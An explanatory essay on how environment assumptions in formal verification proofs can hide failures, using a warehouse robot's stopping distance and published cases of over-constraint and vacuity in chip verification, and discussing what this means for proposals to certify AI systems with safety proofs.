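# Environment assumptions in safety proofs: how they hide failures, and what this means for provably safe AI

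## What a safety proof promises and what it takes as given

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check that a system, such as a computer chip, a program or a robot's controller, behaves as its designers intend. A test examines one run of the system, while a proof covers every run that a mathematical model of the system allows, even if there are infinitely many. But the proof is about the model, and it relies on environment assumptions, which are statements about the system's surroundings that an engineer writes down and the proof tool accepts without checking. If one of these assumptions is false, the real system can fail even if the proof has no mathematical mistakes.

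Some researchers propose to certify AI systems in this way. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes "guaranteed safe" AI, in which a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that a system meets a safety specification relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that AI agents should learn such models as they act. Engineers who verify chips and software have long worked with proofs that depend on a model of the surroundings, and their record is the closest thing to evidence of how far such certificates could be trusted.

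### What goes into a proof

An engineer gives the tool a model of the system, S, a model of its environment, E, and a specification, P. The system might be a chip design, a program, or the rules by which a robot decides when to brake. The environment is everything that acts on the system, including the people around it, its input signals, and the friction of the floor. The specification is a formal statement of the property that the system should have. The tool then tries to determine whether S in E satisfies P.

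A proof means that no run of S and E together violates P. A counterexample is a run that does. SBY, a tool for checking chip designs, prints that run clock cycle by clock cycle, so an engineer can follow it from the start to the failure. YosysHQ's *Interpreting results FAQS* explains that the property normally fails in the last cycle. A tool can also run out of time and return neither result, which often happens on large designs.

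The boundary between a system and its environment is partly a choice. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary based on a 1997 paper by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, defines the environment as the part of the real world relevant to the project, and the machine as the computer-based thing the project will build and connect to it. If a project builds only a robot's control software, the robot's brakes belong to the environment, and any proof about the software needs an assumption about how hard they grip.

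### A robot that must stop in time

Suppose a warehouse robot drives at 2 m/s, takes 0.1 s to react when a person comes within a set distance, and then brakes at 2 m/s². The specification is that it must not touch a person while it is moving. During the reaction time the robot covers 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 m. Braking takes 2/2 = 1 s and covers 2²/(2 × 2) = 1.0 m. The robot therefore needs 1.2 m and 1.1 s to stop.

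If people stood still, a reaction distance of 1.2 m would do. But in those 1.1 s, someone who walks towards the robot at w metres per second covers another 1.1w metres, so the robot must start reacting at a distance of

1.2 + 1.1w metres.

At a brisk walking pace of w = 1.5 m/s, that distance is 2.85 m. If the manufacturer has set the reaction distance to 1.5 m, solving 1.2 + 1.1w = 1.5 gives w ≈ 0.27, so the robot can be proved safe only by assuming that people approach at no more than about 0.27 m/s, much slower than a normal walk. Under the assumption w = 1.5 m/s, the tool would instead return a counterexample in which the person comes within 1.5 m and collides with the robot about 0.47 s later, while the robot is still moving at almost 1.3 m/s.

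| What the proof assumes about people | Reaction distance the proof needs |
|---|---|
| Nobody is in the robot's area while it moves | None |
| They stand still | 1.2 m |
| They approach at up to 0.27 m/s | 1.5 m |
| They approach at up to 1.5 m/s | 2.85 m |
| They approach at up to 3 m/s | 4.5 m |
| They may approach at any speed | No distance is enough |

If the proof assumes that the area is empty when the robot starts and that nobody enters while it moves, the proof works for any robot, even one without brakes. That assumption may well be true behind a fence whose gate stays locked until the robot has stopped, but then the fence keeps people safe. If the proof sets no limit on people's speed, no reaction distance is enough, so a proof of this property has to assume something about people.

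The arithmetic is a special case of a theorem that Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. Their robot can follow curves and can accelerate. For a robot at speed v with braking power b, reaction delay ε and maximum acceleration A, among obstacles no faster than V, the distance to an obstacle must exceed

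v²/(2b) + V·v/b + (A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·(v + V)).

With the numbers above and A = 0, this comes to 1.2 + 1.1V. The general formula also exposes assumptions that the hand calculation made silently. If the robot may still speed up at 1 m/s² during its reaction time, the 2.85 m becomes about 3.03 m. If a wet floor halves its braking to 1 m/s², the figure is 5.35 m. (Industrial practice has a formula of the same shape. The version that *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* applies adds margins for human reach and for errors in the measured positions; with those margins at zero it, too, gives 1.2 + 1.1w here.)

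In Mitsch and colleagues' model, an obstacle can move in any direction at any speed up to V, and can change both in each control cycle. The proof has to hold for every possible movement, so they don't try to predict where people will go. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism, meaning that the model includes a set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. It is a cautious way to model a person, but it still requires choosing a value for V.

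A stronger safety guarantee can require more assumptions. Mitsch and colleagues prove a property they call passive safety, which means that the robot doesn't touch anyone while it is moving. A robot that stops in someone's path satisfies this property even if the person then walks into it. They also prove a stronger property, under which the robot leaves moving obstacles enough room to stop. For that they must assume, besides the obstacles' top speed, a minimum for how hard the obstacles can brake and a maximum for how long they take to react. In a warehouse, all of these assumptions would have to hold for the people there.

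The proof cannot confirm that V is right. In a factory, V can come from a standard. *Safety of machinery* (2024), from the International Organization for Standardization, governs how far a light curtain or pressure-sensitive mat must be from a dangerous machine part. Its walking and arm speeds are based on practical experience. It covers people aged 14 and over and leaves out running, jumping and falling. Its procedure includes a step in which the user confirms that the application fits the document's assumptions. This step is separate from the calculation, and someone has to carry it out on the factory floor.

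### If A holds, then G holds

In every such result, the tool has proved that if the assumptions A hold, then the guarantee G holds. In the logic that Mitsch and colleagues use, the formula is F → [α]G, which means that every run of the program α that starts in a state where F is true leads to a state where G is true. The program α describes both the robot and its surroundings.

Assumptions can enter this formula in two places. Some are stated in F, such as the assumption that the robot starts from rest. Others are inside α, such as the speed limit on obstacles. The program gives the obstacle an arbitrary velocity and then tests whether that velocity is within V. A run that fails the test ends and counts neither for nor against the guarantee. A reader who looked only at F and G would not see that the proof assumes a limit on how fast people move.

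The conditional "if A, then G" is false only when A is true and G is false. If A is false, the conditional is true whether or not G holds. Suppose the safety proof for the robot with the 1.5 m reaction distance assumes that people approach at no more than 0.27 m/s, and the robot runs into someone walking at 1.5 m/s. The theorem is still true, because it covers only people who approach at 0.27 m/s or less.

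In the extreme case, no run satisfies A. An engineer might assume in one file that people approach at no more than 1 m/s and in another, by mistake, that they approach at no less than 2 m/s. No person fits both assumptions, so a tool can prove that the robot never touches anyone and also that it always does. This is a case of vacuity, in which a proof succeeds although some part of the specification had no effect on the result. A consistent assumption can also do harm. "Nobody moves faster than 0.27 m/s" is consistent, and some people do move that slowly, but a proof that relies on it does not cover anyone who moves faster.

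### Too weak and too strong

An environment assumption can be wrong by being too weak, so that it allows behaviour that never occurs, or too strong, so that it rules out behaviour that can occur. Chip verification engineers call environment assumptions "constraints", so they call the second fault over-constraint.

Suppose an engineer has correctly designed a robot that reacts at 2.85 m, but forgets to set a sensible limit on people's speed and allows 10 m/s. The tool returns a counterexample in which a sprinter hits the robot. The engineer reads the trace, sees that nobody sprints in this warehouse, and tightens the assumption, having lost an afternoon to the mistake.

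A weak assumption can seriously delay verification. Keng and Veneris, in *Automated Debugging of Missing Input Constraints in a Formal Verification Environment*, report that many counterexamples in the chip industry come from missing constraints rather than faults in the design, and that identifying those constraints by hand often dominates the verification effort. Engineers can't reach real bugs deep in a design until they have cleared away these spurious failures. But they will notice a weak assumption, because it makes a check fail.

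When an assumption is too strong, the tool shows the engineer no sign of the problem. It looks for counterexamples only among the runs that satisfy the assumptions A. If every run that breaks the specification also breaks A, the tool finds no counterexample and returns a proof that looks exactly like one based on sound assumptions. Parmar, Singleton and Jacob, in *The Importance of Complete Signoff Methodology for Formal Verification*, report from practice at Synopsys, a company that sells chip-design software, that engineers routinely debug false failures and so discover the missing constraint, whereas an excessive constraint is much harder to catch and may be masking a real bug.

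Let R be the set of things that people near the robot can really do, and let A now stand for the set that the assumption allows. The proof carries over to the real warehouse if everything in R is also in A. Spurious counterexamples come from behaviour in A but outside R, and missed failures come from behaviour in R but outside A. If the specification must hold on every run, shrinking A can remove counterexamples but never create one, so it can't break an existing proof. An assumption can also be too broad and too narrow at once. For example, "People approach only from the front, at up to 10 m/s" allows speeds that people in the warehouse can't reach and leaves out anyone who steps from behind a shelf.

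As a result, assumptions tend to get stricter during everyday verification work. A failed check prompts the engineer to add or tighten an assumption. After a check passes, the assumptions go unreviewed unless someone deliberately looks for over-constraint.

An example from Keng and Veneris shows how easily an assumption added to remove a failure can rule out too much. A counter has two inputs, *a*, which makes it count, and *b*, which resets it. The property says that from a certain state, if *a* is on, the counter moves to the next state. The tool finds a counterexample in which *b* resets the counter halfway. The right repair is to assume that *b* stays off. But the failure also goes away if we assume that *a* is never on, so the counter never counts, or that *b* is always on, so it never leaves its starting state. In both cases the property passes only because the situation it describes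 never arises.

They then automatically generated simple candidate constraints for seven failing properties in three real designs and re-ran the tool with each candidate that survived a first filter. Sixteen constraints made a property pass non-vacuously, and twenty-six made it pass vacuously. The disappearance of a counterexample is therefore poor evidence that the new assumption is right. The ratio doesn't estimate human error, because the constraints came from a short list of templates and an engineer who understands the design should do better.

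Strong assumptions also make the tool faster, which makes them tempting. Safarpour (2018), in *Formal fundamentals*, recalls a customer whose problem was too hard for the tool, "so I added some constraints, got all proofs and moved on". Safarpour, also at Synopsys, compares the task to searching a square 100 units long and 100 wide, divided into 10,000 cells that might each hold a bug. If a constraint keeps the search to lengths and widths below 10, the tool finishes quickly because it checks only 100 cells, but it would miss any bug in the other 9,900. Experienced engineers sometimes restrict the search this way on purpose, but they split the square into parts and prove every part, so that their assumptions together cover the whole square.

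## How assumptions hide failures: the record from chip verification

An engineer who splits the square into parts knows which cells each proof leaves out, but has no such list for accidental over-constraints. Some of them make a proof entirely vacuous, which the right check will reveal. Others exclude only one kind of legal input, and everything else looks normal.

### Assumptions that contradict one another

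The two speed limits in the robot example, at most 1 m/s and at least 2 m/s, exclude every run from the start, and anyone who sees them side by side will notice. But the number of constraints on a chip can grow from dozens to hundreds, and Siemens' *How Good Properties Can be Over-constrained and How to Fix It* warns that one engineer soon can't picture how they overlap. Constraints that are reasonable individually can together rule out inputs that the chip will receive.

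An assumption can also hold at first and become impossible to satisfy later in a run. Agarwal, Hylander and colleagues, in *Compositional Reasoning Gotchas in Practice*, give an example based on a real design. Block A sends packets to block B, which keeps them in a queue with eight places and signals each time it removes one. A counter goes up when A sends and down when B removes. The engineer wants to prove that B never signals a removal from an empty queue, and to do so assumes that A never overfills the queue, so that the count never exceeds 8. Now suppose B has a bug and signals a removal when the queue is empty:

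1. The count is 0 and B signals a removal, which violates the property.
2. The counter has four bits, so it can only hold values from 0 to 15. Subtracting 1 from 0 makes it wrap around to 15.
3. Since 15 is more than 8, the assumption about A is now false, although A has done nothing wrong.
4. No next input can satisfy the assumption, so the run cannot continue. Engineers call this a dead end.

Some tools discard runs that finish in a dead end. Every run that exposes this bug ends that way, so such a tool reports the property as proved. The assumption described A fairly, but it hid the bug because the bug corrupted the counter that the assumption refers to. Agarwal and colleagues fix this by rewording the assumption as "when the count is 8, A does not send", which describes the same behavior of A but can still be satisfied when the counter reads 15.

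Tools discard dead ends because engineers rely on it. Engineers often describe illegal inputs with a small state machine that moves to an error state, then assume that the machine never reaches that state. They expect the tool to discard any run that is about to reach it. But the standard for SystemVerilog, the language they use to write designs and properties, doesn't specify what tools should do with dead ends. Agarwal and colleagues report that some tools never discard them unless told to, and others discard only short ones. The same files can therefore produce a counterexample in one tool and a proof in another.

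### A trigger that never occurs

Many properties have the form "if this happens, that must follow", and they pass automatically if the first part never happens. Siemens illustrates the problem with traffic lights. In many European countries red and amber come on together before green, while American lights go straight from red to green. Suppose a controller supports both sequences and has an input that selects the country. An engineer working on the American version assumes that this input is always set to "United States". Every property that begins "when red and amber are on together" now passes, even if the European sequence would give green to two crossing roads at once.

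The proofs about the American sequence still hold. If the company later sells the controller in Germany, anyone who checks the old list of results will see that every property passed.

### Legal inputs that go missing

An over-constraint is harder to notice when the trigger still occurs and the tool can still produce ordinary-looking runs. *Discover Over-Constraints by Leveraging Formal Tool*, by Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA, gives a small example. A constraint on two four-bit inputs, *a* and *b*, contains the condition that a + b is greater than 15. The language calculates this sum in four bits as well, so 9 + 8 gives 1 instead of 17, and the condition is never true. It looks right to anyone who reads it as ordinary arithmetic, in which 120 of the 256 possible pairs have a sum above 15. If the constraint permits some operating mode only under that condition, the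 verification leaves out that mode.

In *Systematic Constraint Relaxation (SCR)*, a second NVIDIA team (Chatterjee, Kachhadiya and colleagues) gives the example of a design that accepts two types of packet. The specification requires a certain field in type 1 packets to hold one of three values. An engineer writes the constraint without limiting it to type 1, so it applies to both types. If type 2 packets also have this field, and any value is legal there, the verification covers only three of those values. With an eight-bit field, it would miss 253 of the 256 possible values. Packets of both types still flow through the design, and most of what an engineer might look at seems fine.

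Both NVIDIA teams were working on constraints for random testing, in which a solver picks random inputs that satisfy the constraints and engineers simulate the chip on them. Inputs that violate the constraints never reach the design, just as in a proof. But a successful proof appears to cover every input, whereas nobody thinks that a clean run of random tests does.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

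An engineer can review every constraint in a file and still miss the assumptions built into the tool's settings or the meaning of the language. In their textbook *Formal Verification, 2nd Edition* (2023), Erik Seligman, Tom Schubert and M Kumar devote a chapter, *Formal verification's greatest bloopers*, to "formally proven" designs that turned out to contain errors. They sort the causes into misuse of the assertion language, vacuity, implicit or unstated assumptions, and division of labour. Their remedies include reviewing the reset conditions and running the assumptions in simulation, where an assumption that real inputs violate will show up as a failure.

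Reset conditions matter because they set the state from which a proof begins, usually the state the chip enters when it is switched on or restarted. Suppose an engineer specifies that every register starts at zero, but the real restart leaves one register as it was. The proof then covers the first time the chip is switched on but may not cover the second.

A limit on running time can also be an unwritten assumption. On a large design, engineers often settle for a bounded proof, which covers runs only up to a certain number of clock cycles. ZipCPU (2019), a blog by the designer of a small processor of that name, describes a bug that such a proof could miss. A module compressed data by looking for repeats among the last 521 words it had sent. After a warning about a mistyped number, the engineer removed the comparison that enforced this limit. The module then accepted a match 522 words back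 and sent the wrong data. Nobody had formally verified this module, but a bounded check that started from reset and stopped after 500 cycles would have missed the bug, because the module cannot send 522 words in that time.

The assertion language itself has caused some odd mistakes. Bisht, Korchemny and Seligman, in *SystemVerilog Assertion Linting*, collected cases from Intel's projects:

- A designer wanted to check that a signal stayed on for eight clock cycles. A clock signal rises and falls once in each cycle, and the designer hadn't specified which change to count. The tool counted both and checked only four cycles.
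- Some users gave an assertion the constant 1 as its clock, thinking that this would keep it active all the time. The tool evaluates such an assertion when its clock changes, and a constant never changes, so it never checked anything.
- A missing semicolon turned the second of two checks into an instruction attached to the first. The tool no longer checked it continuously.

Several companies had trouble with properties requiring that something eventually happen, such as a grant arriving after every request. Under a 2009 revision of the standard, one common way to write such a property counts as true unless some finite run disproves it. No finite run can, since the grant might still come later, so the property passes even in a design that never grants anything. Agarwal and colleagues, who had used the older meaning, write that the change surprised them. Bisht and colleagues found that some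 tools followed the new meaning while others kept the old one, so a check written before the revision could stop working without anyone editing it.

Such mistakes do more damage in an assumption than in a property. Bisht and colleagues saw designers write "not (a implies b)" when they meant "if a, then not b". The first expression means that *a* is on in every cycle and *b* is always off. This usually fails as a property to prove, so the designer soon finds out. As an assumption, it would cause no failure, but it would allow only one of the four possible combinations of *a* and *b* when the designer meant to allow three.

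Bisht and colleagues call their cases of these language errors very rare. In one Intel project, assertions helped to find 20% of all the logic bugs discovered before manufacture, and only 2% of the bugs were due to incorrect assertions. These numbers are good evidence that assertions are worth writing, but weaker evidence that few assertions are empty, because an assertion that always passes is unlikely to prompt anyone to file a bug.

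### How over-constraints get in

Ouyang and colleagues name four sources. Some constraints are of poor quality, like the one with the four-bit sum. Others come from an older design and no longer match the current specification. Engineers add some temporarily, early in a project, when the design or the code that checks it is still unstable. And some belong to one scenario but end up in a shared file. For example, a team studying a warehouse robot among slow walkers might limit people to 0.5 m/s. If the team saves that limit in the shared file, every other team's proof will inherit it.

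Old and temporary constraints accumulate because companies reuse their verification files from one chip to the next. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, a test environment usually has between 1,000 and 20,000 constraints, sometimes more. Engineers add some of them to keep tests away from a known bug, and intend to delete them once the bug is fixed. If they forget, the tests never check whether the fix works, and any new bug in the same area stays hidden too.

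Reviewing the results does not always reveal the mistake either. Engineers normally look for missing inputs in a coverage report, which lists the situations the tests have reached and lets engineers mark others as illegal. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that the same person often writes the constraint and marks situations as illegal. If that person has misread the specification, they will make the same mistake both times, and the report will look complete.

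Formal verification can also hide failures through the habit of answering a counterexample with a new assumption. As Keng, Qin and colleagues observe, the user typically doesn't know whether the fault lies in the design, in the property or in a missing assumption, so the new assumption may exclude the run in which the tool found a real bug.

Practitioners also disagree about how many constraints to start with. Agarwal and colleagues list two pieces of advice that circulate among users of these tools. One is to start with as few as possible, so as not to miss bugs. The other is to start with too many, so that designers don't waste time on false failures. The second approach is reasonable only if somebody later removes the excess constraints.

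Pressure to finish can also lead engineers to add constraints. The customer in Safarpour's anecdote had a list of properties on which the tool had either given up or checked only a limited number of cycles. The extra constraints turned many of these into full proofs, each marked with a green tick. According to Safarpour, the customer took the ticks as confirmation that the design had no bugs. Safarpour doesn't say in the anecdote whether it had any.

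### How often it happens

The best-known figures come from IBM's laboratory in Haifa, where Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David and colleagues worked on formal verification of the company's hardware in the 1990s. In the first runs on a new design, about 20% of formulas were trivially valid, meaning that they passed without testing the design in any meaningful way. These cases always pointed to a real problem in the design, the formula or the model of the environment. For each formula that passed non-trivially, the tool produced an example of a run in which the formula mattered, and examining these examples exposed a problem for about 10% of the formulas. At these rates, if 100 formulas all passed, about 28 of them would involve a problem.

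This number describes first attempts, when the environment model is at its roughest. It is also about thirty years old and counts every kind of problem, including plain mistakes in a formula, so it can't serve as the defect rate of finished proofs today. Later experience also qualified the word "always". Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015) note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers do not regard every vacuous result as a problem. The paper therefore concentrates on properties whose trigger never occurs. For that narrower group, they repeat the original claim, saying that in their experience such vacuity always indicates a problem.

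The IBM figures cover proofs that are at least partly empty. Chatterjee and colleagues give the most detailed count of a different failure, in which an otherwise working setup leaves out some legal inputs. Their program switches off one constraint, generates an input that violates it, and runs the test. If the test passes even though the input was supposed to be illegal, the constraint was probably too strict. In an overnight run of 300 tests on one NVIDIA test environment, the program flagged 22 over-constraints.

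Nineteen of the 22 had not reduced coverage. Most were like the packet example, except that the field had no meaning in the second packet type, so its value made no difference. The other three excluded situations the engineers should have been testing. The team was already tracking one of these. Nobody had known about the other two, which involved complicated combinations of settings. One came from a misreading of the specification and the other from a coding error.

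The method found two previously unknown gaps in one test environment, but it was bound to miss some. A test can fail because the input was illegal or because it hit a genuine bug. The program cannot distinguish these cases, so it draws no conclusion from a failed test. Chatterjee and colleagues do not report that either gap had concealed a fault in the chip. They withhold the details because these would reveal the chip's internal design.

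Ouyang and colleagues later used a formal tool for the same purpose. They translated the constraints into a form the tool could read and used it to find which values each input could still take. Designers could then compare these with the values they had intended. On a part of an NVIDIA chip that handles displays, the whole procedure took less than three hours on average and found "several" over-constraints, though the team gives no count. The team says engineers usually discover over-constraints late in a project, when repairs are expensive.

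### How far to trust the record

A verified design can also fail because its specification lacks a property. The engineer behind ZipCPU describes such a case in their own data cache, a small fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data. The engineer verified the cache formally from the beginning and proved that it always returned the right value and obeyed the rules of the bus that connects it to main memory. The first time the processor ran with the new cache in simulation, it froze. The engineer had never checked that the cache's "busy" signal would switch off after it delivered a result. No assumption had excluded this failure, and even a perfect model of the environment would not have supplied the missing property. The engineer now always uses the verification tool to produce a run in which the cache returns to idle.

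In other accounts, one component's proof relies on assumptions about another component. Agarwal and colleagues describe a deadlock that two separate proofs missed because each assumed the other's conclusion. ZipCPU (2018) describes how a shortcut for combining proofs could let a faulty design pass.

Much of the remaining evidence comes from companies with something to sell. Safarpour works for Synopsys, as do Parmar and colleagues, whose main case is a branch predictor (the part of a processor that guesses which instructions will come next). Safarpour's article recommends Synopsys's own tool for finding over-constraints, and Siemens sells competing tools. These vendors have a reason to make the danger sound common, but also a reason not to put customers off formal verification. The reports from Intel, IBM and NVIDIA carry more weight because their engineers were describing mistakes in their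 own projects. But they chose which mistakes to publish, and companies rarely publish a full post-mortem of a missed bug. None of the Intel or NVIDIA reports identifies an over-constraint as the cause of a fault in a chip that reached customers.

The failures also don't show how often proofs succeed. For its Core i7 processor, Intel made formal verification the main check on the execution cluster, the component that determines how each of the processor's basic operations behaves. According to *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel® Core™ i7 Processor Execution Engine*, the company dropped coverage-driven testing of that component entirely. Intel was evidently confident that its engineers could get the assumptions right on a commercial product. They had an advantage because an execution cluster's environment consists of other parts of the same chip, which Intel also designed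 and could inspect.

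## Detecting empty proofs and generating witnesses

Like the traffic-light properties, the specification "an acknowledgment follows every request" passes automatically if no request ever occurs. Beatty and Bryant called this problem antecedent failure in *Formally Verifying a Microprocessor Using a Simulation Methodology* (1994), after the logician's term for the "if" part of a conditional. Gurfinkel and Chechik point out in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) that when the environment controls the requests, it can make the specification true on its own.

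A tool can detect antecedent failure by checking separately whether the "if" part ever happens. But even when it does happen, part of a specification can have no effect on whether the specification holds. Suppose a robot must brake whenever a person is near, and a fault keeps its brakes on permanently. People come near the robot and it obeys the rule, but it would brake whether or not they were there. In 2001 Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, from the IBM group that had found many trivially valid formulas, published a definition of vacuity that covers both cases and a fast method for detecting many instances of it.

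### Replacing part of the specification

The method uses a model checker, a tool that explores the states a model can reach and determines whether a formula holds. A formula usually contains smaller formulas, called subformulas. In the robot's rule, "always, if a person is near, the robot brakes in the next step", the subformulas include "a person is near" and "the robot brakes".

A subformula affects a formula in a given model if replacing it with some other formula can change whether the whole formula is true in that model. A formula is vacuous in a model if it is true there and at least one of its subformulas does not affect it. Write φ[ψ ← x] for the formula φ with x in place of the subformula ψ. A formula φ that holds in a model M is then vacuous if, for some ψ,

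M satisfies φ[ψ ← x] for every formula x.

Taken literally, this requires infinitely many checks, because x could be anything from "the robot beeps" to "the robot has turned left twice". But if ψ occurs only once, a single replacement is enough. The less often "the robot brakes" is true, the harder the rule is to satisfy, so the hardest replacement is *false*, the formula that never holds. If the rule holds with *false*, it holds with every other replacement. For "a person is near", the hardest replacement is *true*, because the rule gets harder to satisfy the more often that subformula is true.

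In general, the tool chooses by polarity, which is whether a subformula is under an even or odd number of negations. It replaces the subformula with *false* if the number is even and with *true* if it is odd. "If A, then B" means "not A, or B", so it adds one negation to A and none to B.

The tool can also skip the larger subformulas. If "the robot brakes in the next step" has no effect on the rule, then neither does "the robot brakes", because changing the smaller formula is just one way of changing the larger one. It is therefore enough to test the minimal subformulas, which have no smaller formula inside them. The robot's rule has two:

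- **Replace "the robot brakes" with *false*.** The rule now demands that something impossible happen one step after a person is near. A model can satisfy this only if no person is ever near. An assumption may be keeping people out or, like the one about the packet queue, cutting off every run in which they appear.
- **Replace "a person is near" with *true*.** The rule now demands that the robot brake in every step after the first. If the model satisfies this, the robot brakes whether or not anyone is there.

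If both modified rules fail, the original is not vacuous.

*LASA* (2025), which applies vacuity checks to chip-security properties written with the help of language models, reproduces a theorem that limits how long such checks take. If checking a formula of length n takes time C(n), checking it for vacuity takes time proportional to at most n × C(n). The IBM group's own method is faster. It accepts only certain forms of specification and replaces only one subformula in each, so it needs just one extra check. In the robot's rule, it would replace "the robot brakes", so it would detect that nobody ever comes near but miss the jammed brakes.

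In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi investigated how much the IBM method misses. One of their examples is a multiplier circuit whose specification includes the property that if an operation starts and both inputs are valid, the output is valid. The IBM method reported no problems with this circuit. They then replaced each minimal subformula in turn, and 20 of the 24 modified versions of that property still passed. When they looked into why, they found that the environment model never assigned a value to the input that starts an operation. They also found that an overflow could corrupt the top bit of the exponent, and that the output was always valid, whatever the inputs, so the engineers could have proved a stronger property.

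They then checked 588 formulas on 88 models. Of the 470 formulas that passed, 100 were vacuous in at least one subformula. The IBM method, which could handle only 411 of the 588, found 34 vacuous ones. The collection included puzzles and games such as tic-tac-toe, so these rates don't carry over to industrial proofs, but the comparison suggests that a single replacement misses many vacuous formulas. In most cases the thorough check took little longer than an ordinary one, because Purandare and Somenzi's program evaluates the original formula and all its modified versions together and reuses partial results.

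*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper about software that controls AI agents, reports that vacuity checking has since become a standard step in commercial model checkers. Agent-control software often uses a command or a test suite to decide whether an agent has finished its task, and the paper reports that no equivalent check exists for these commands and test suites. A test suite can pass because it tests nothing, just as the robot's rule can pass because nobody comes near. For computer-checked mathematics, *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a test similar to vacuity checking. The test replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one to see whether the proof still works.

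### A run in which the specification matters

A check that passes usually gives the engineer no run to look at. A witness provides a concrete run in which the system satisfies the specification non-trivially, such as when a person comes near and the robot brakes.

Model checkers print counterexamples, so the obvious way to get a witness is to ask the tool to prove the negation of the specification. When that proof fails, the tool prints a run in which the original specification holds. But it can print any such run, and it may well print one in which a robot satisfies the braking rule because it drives through an empty aisle and nobody comes near it.

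The modified rule from the vacuity check gives a better result. The tool tries to prove "always, if a person is near, *false* in the next step". If people can come near the robot, this proof fails too, and the counterexample must include someone near the robot. The tool has already proved that every run satisfies the original rule, so the robot must brake in this one. The IBM group called such a run an interesting witness. Finding it requires no extra proof attempt, because the vacuity check already includes this one.

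A stricter kind of witness shows every part of the specification at work in the same run. For the robot's rule φ, we can describe such a run with the formula

witness(φ) = φ ∧ ¬φ[near ← true] ∧ ¬φ[brakes ← false],

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". A run satisfies this formula if the robot obeys the rule, a person comes near at some point, and at some point after the first step the robot is not braking. The tool then tries to prove ¬witness(φ), which says that no such run exists. If the proof fails, the counterexample is the witness.

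The stricter version can reveal problems that separate checks miss. Suppose a robot chooses one of two modes at start-up: it either drives around aisles closed to people or stands in an open aisle with its brakes on. The braking rule is not vacuous, because the first mode has runs in which the robot isn't braking and the second has runs in which people are near. But no single run has both, so the tool proves ¬witness(φ) and prints no witness. An engineer who looks into why will find that the robot never has to stop for anyone.

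Gurfinkel and Chechik (2004) recommend a vacuity check with every run of a model checker. They consider it essential when the tool produces neither a witness nor a counterexample, because the engineer then has no execution to inspect.

### Cover properties

Chip engineers often write a cover property, which tells the tool to look for a run that reaches a given situation under the current assumptions, for example "a person is within 1.5 m while the robot is moving". The tool either prints such a run or proves that none exists. SBY can also produce a witness for an assertion that has passed, and YosysHQ suggests using such witnesses to guard against over-constraint. An assumption can hide a counterexample even if it shares no logic with the assertion, because it may stop the whole design from making progress. For the same reason, YosysHQ advises engineers to put assumptions on external inputs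 and outputs rather than on internal signals.

SBY also has a cruder check. For each number of clock cycles, it looks for at least one run of that length that satisfies all the assumptions. The two contradictory speed limits in the robot example would fail this check immediately. But suppose both limits apply only while the robot is moving. A parked robot satisfies them for any number of cycles, so the check passes even though the assumptions prevent the robot from ever moving. A cover property for a moving robot would expose the problem.

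If the tool proves that a situation is unreachable, the engineer still has to find out why. An assumption may exclude it, or the system may be unable to reach it under any conditions. For example, a robot without a reverse gear may contain leftover code for reversing, which won't run under any assumptions. Engineers call this dead code, and it is usually harmless.

In *Coverage Models for Formal Verification*, Feng, Chen and Muchandikar check whether any run can reach each line of code, with and without the assumptions. If no run reaches a line even without the assumptions, the line is dead. If a run reaches it without the assumptions but not with them, the assumptions have made it unreachable. The tool takes its targets from the design's own code because good cover properties are hard to write without already knowing where the gaps are, and different engineers will write different ones.

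On one design, this comparison highlighted a line that increases a counter, which the design could reach only without the assumptions. The tool narrowed the cause down to a few constraints, one of which, "enable_cnt == 0", kept the counter switched off. Nobody had intended this constraint. It came from a command in the tool's setup file, where a reviewer could easily overlook it, and neither simulation nor any other proof had checked it. The method found a few similar gaps elsewhere in the team's work.

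Feng and colleagues also tracked one project over time. At first the proof had only a few simple assumptions, and the tool could reach most of the code. As the engineers added constraints, the reachable share fell. At the end of the project they raised it to 100% by excluding the dead code and correcting a few over-constraints. The decline fits the tendency of assumptions to get stricter during everyday work, although some of the added constraints were no doubt correct.

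On a large design, the search may have to stop early, as in a bounded proof, so a line it hasn't reached may still be reachable with a longer run. Reaching a line also doesn't mean that any property checks what the line does. Feng and colleagues examined a proof setup with 5,423 assertions whose engineers had declared the work a success. Of the design's 7,607 registers, 1,375 (18%) had no influence on any of the assertions, so every proof would still have passed if one of those registers had held a wrong value.

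### Which empty results count as faults

A thorough check can also report problems that aren't there. Purandare and Somenzi give the example of the dining philosophers, a standard exercise in which people around a table share chopsticks with their neighbours. The specification says that two neighbours never hold the same chopstick. It describes each philosopher as holding the left chopstick, the right one, both or neither. If the model stores this as two separate facts, "holds left" and "holds right", some of the facts in the specification make no difference, and the check reports them as vacuous. Removing them would shorten the specification without changing its meaning. Purandare and Somenzi consider such reports acceptable given the faults that the check finds.

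Ben-David and colleagues are less willing to accept it. They object that some definitions of vacuity make users wait a long time for results that don't interest them. They propose looking only for "temporal antecedent failure", which extends antecedent failure to triggers that unfold over several steps. For example, the rule "if a person comes near and is still near two steps later, the robot sounds its horn" holds vacuously if an assumption makes everyone leave after one step. People do come near, so a check of the first condition alone finds nothing wrong, but the full trigger never occurs and the rule never requires the robot to sound its horn.

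This failure takes little computation to detect because a model checker already translates each property into an automaton, a state machine that tracks how much of the property has occurred so far in a run. Ben-David and colleagues use that automaton to detect vacuity and explain its cause, and they report a negligible increase in running time. Their check does not flag the philosophers' redundant facts. It would presumably also miss the robot's jammed brakes, because people do come near that robot, so the trigger occurs. An engineer who wants to catch that fault needs the thorough check and has to accept some irrelevant warnings.

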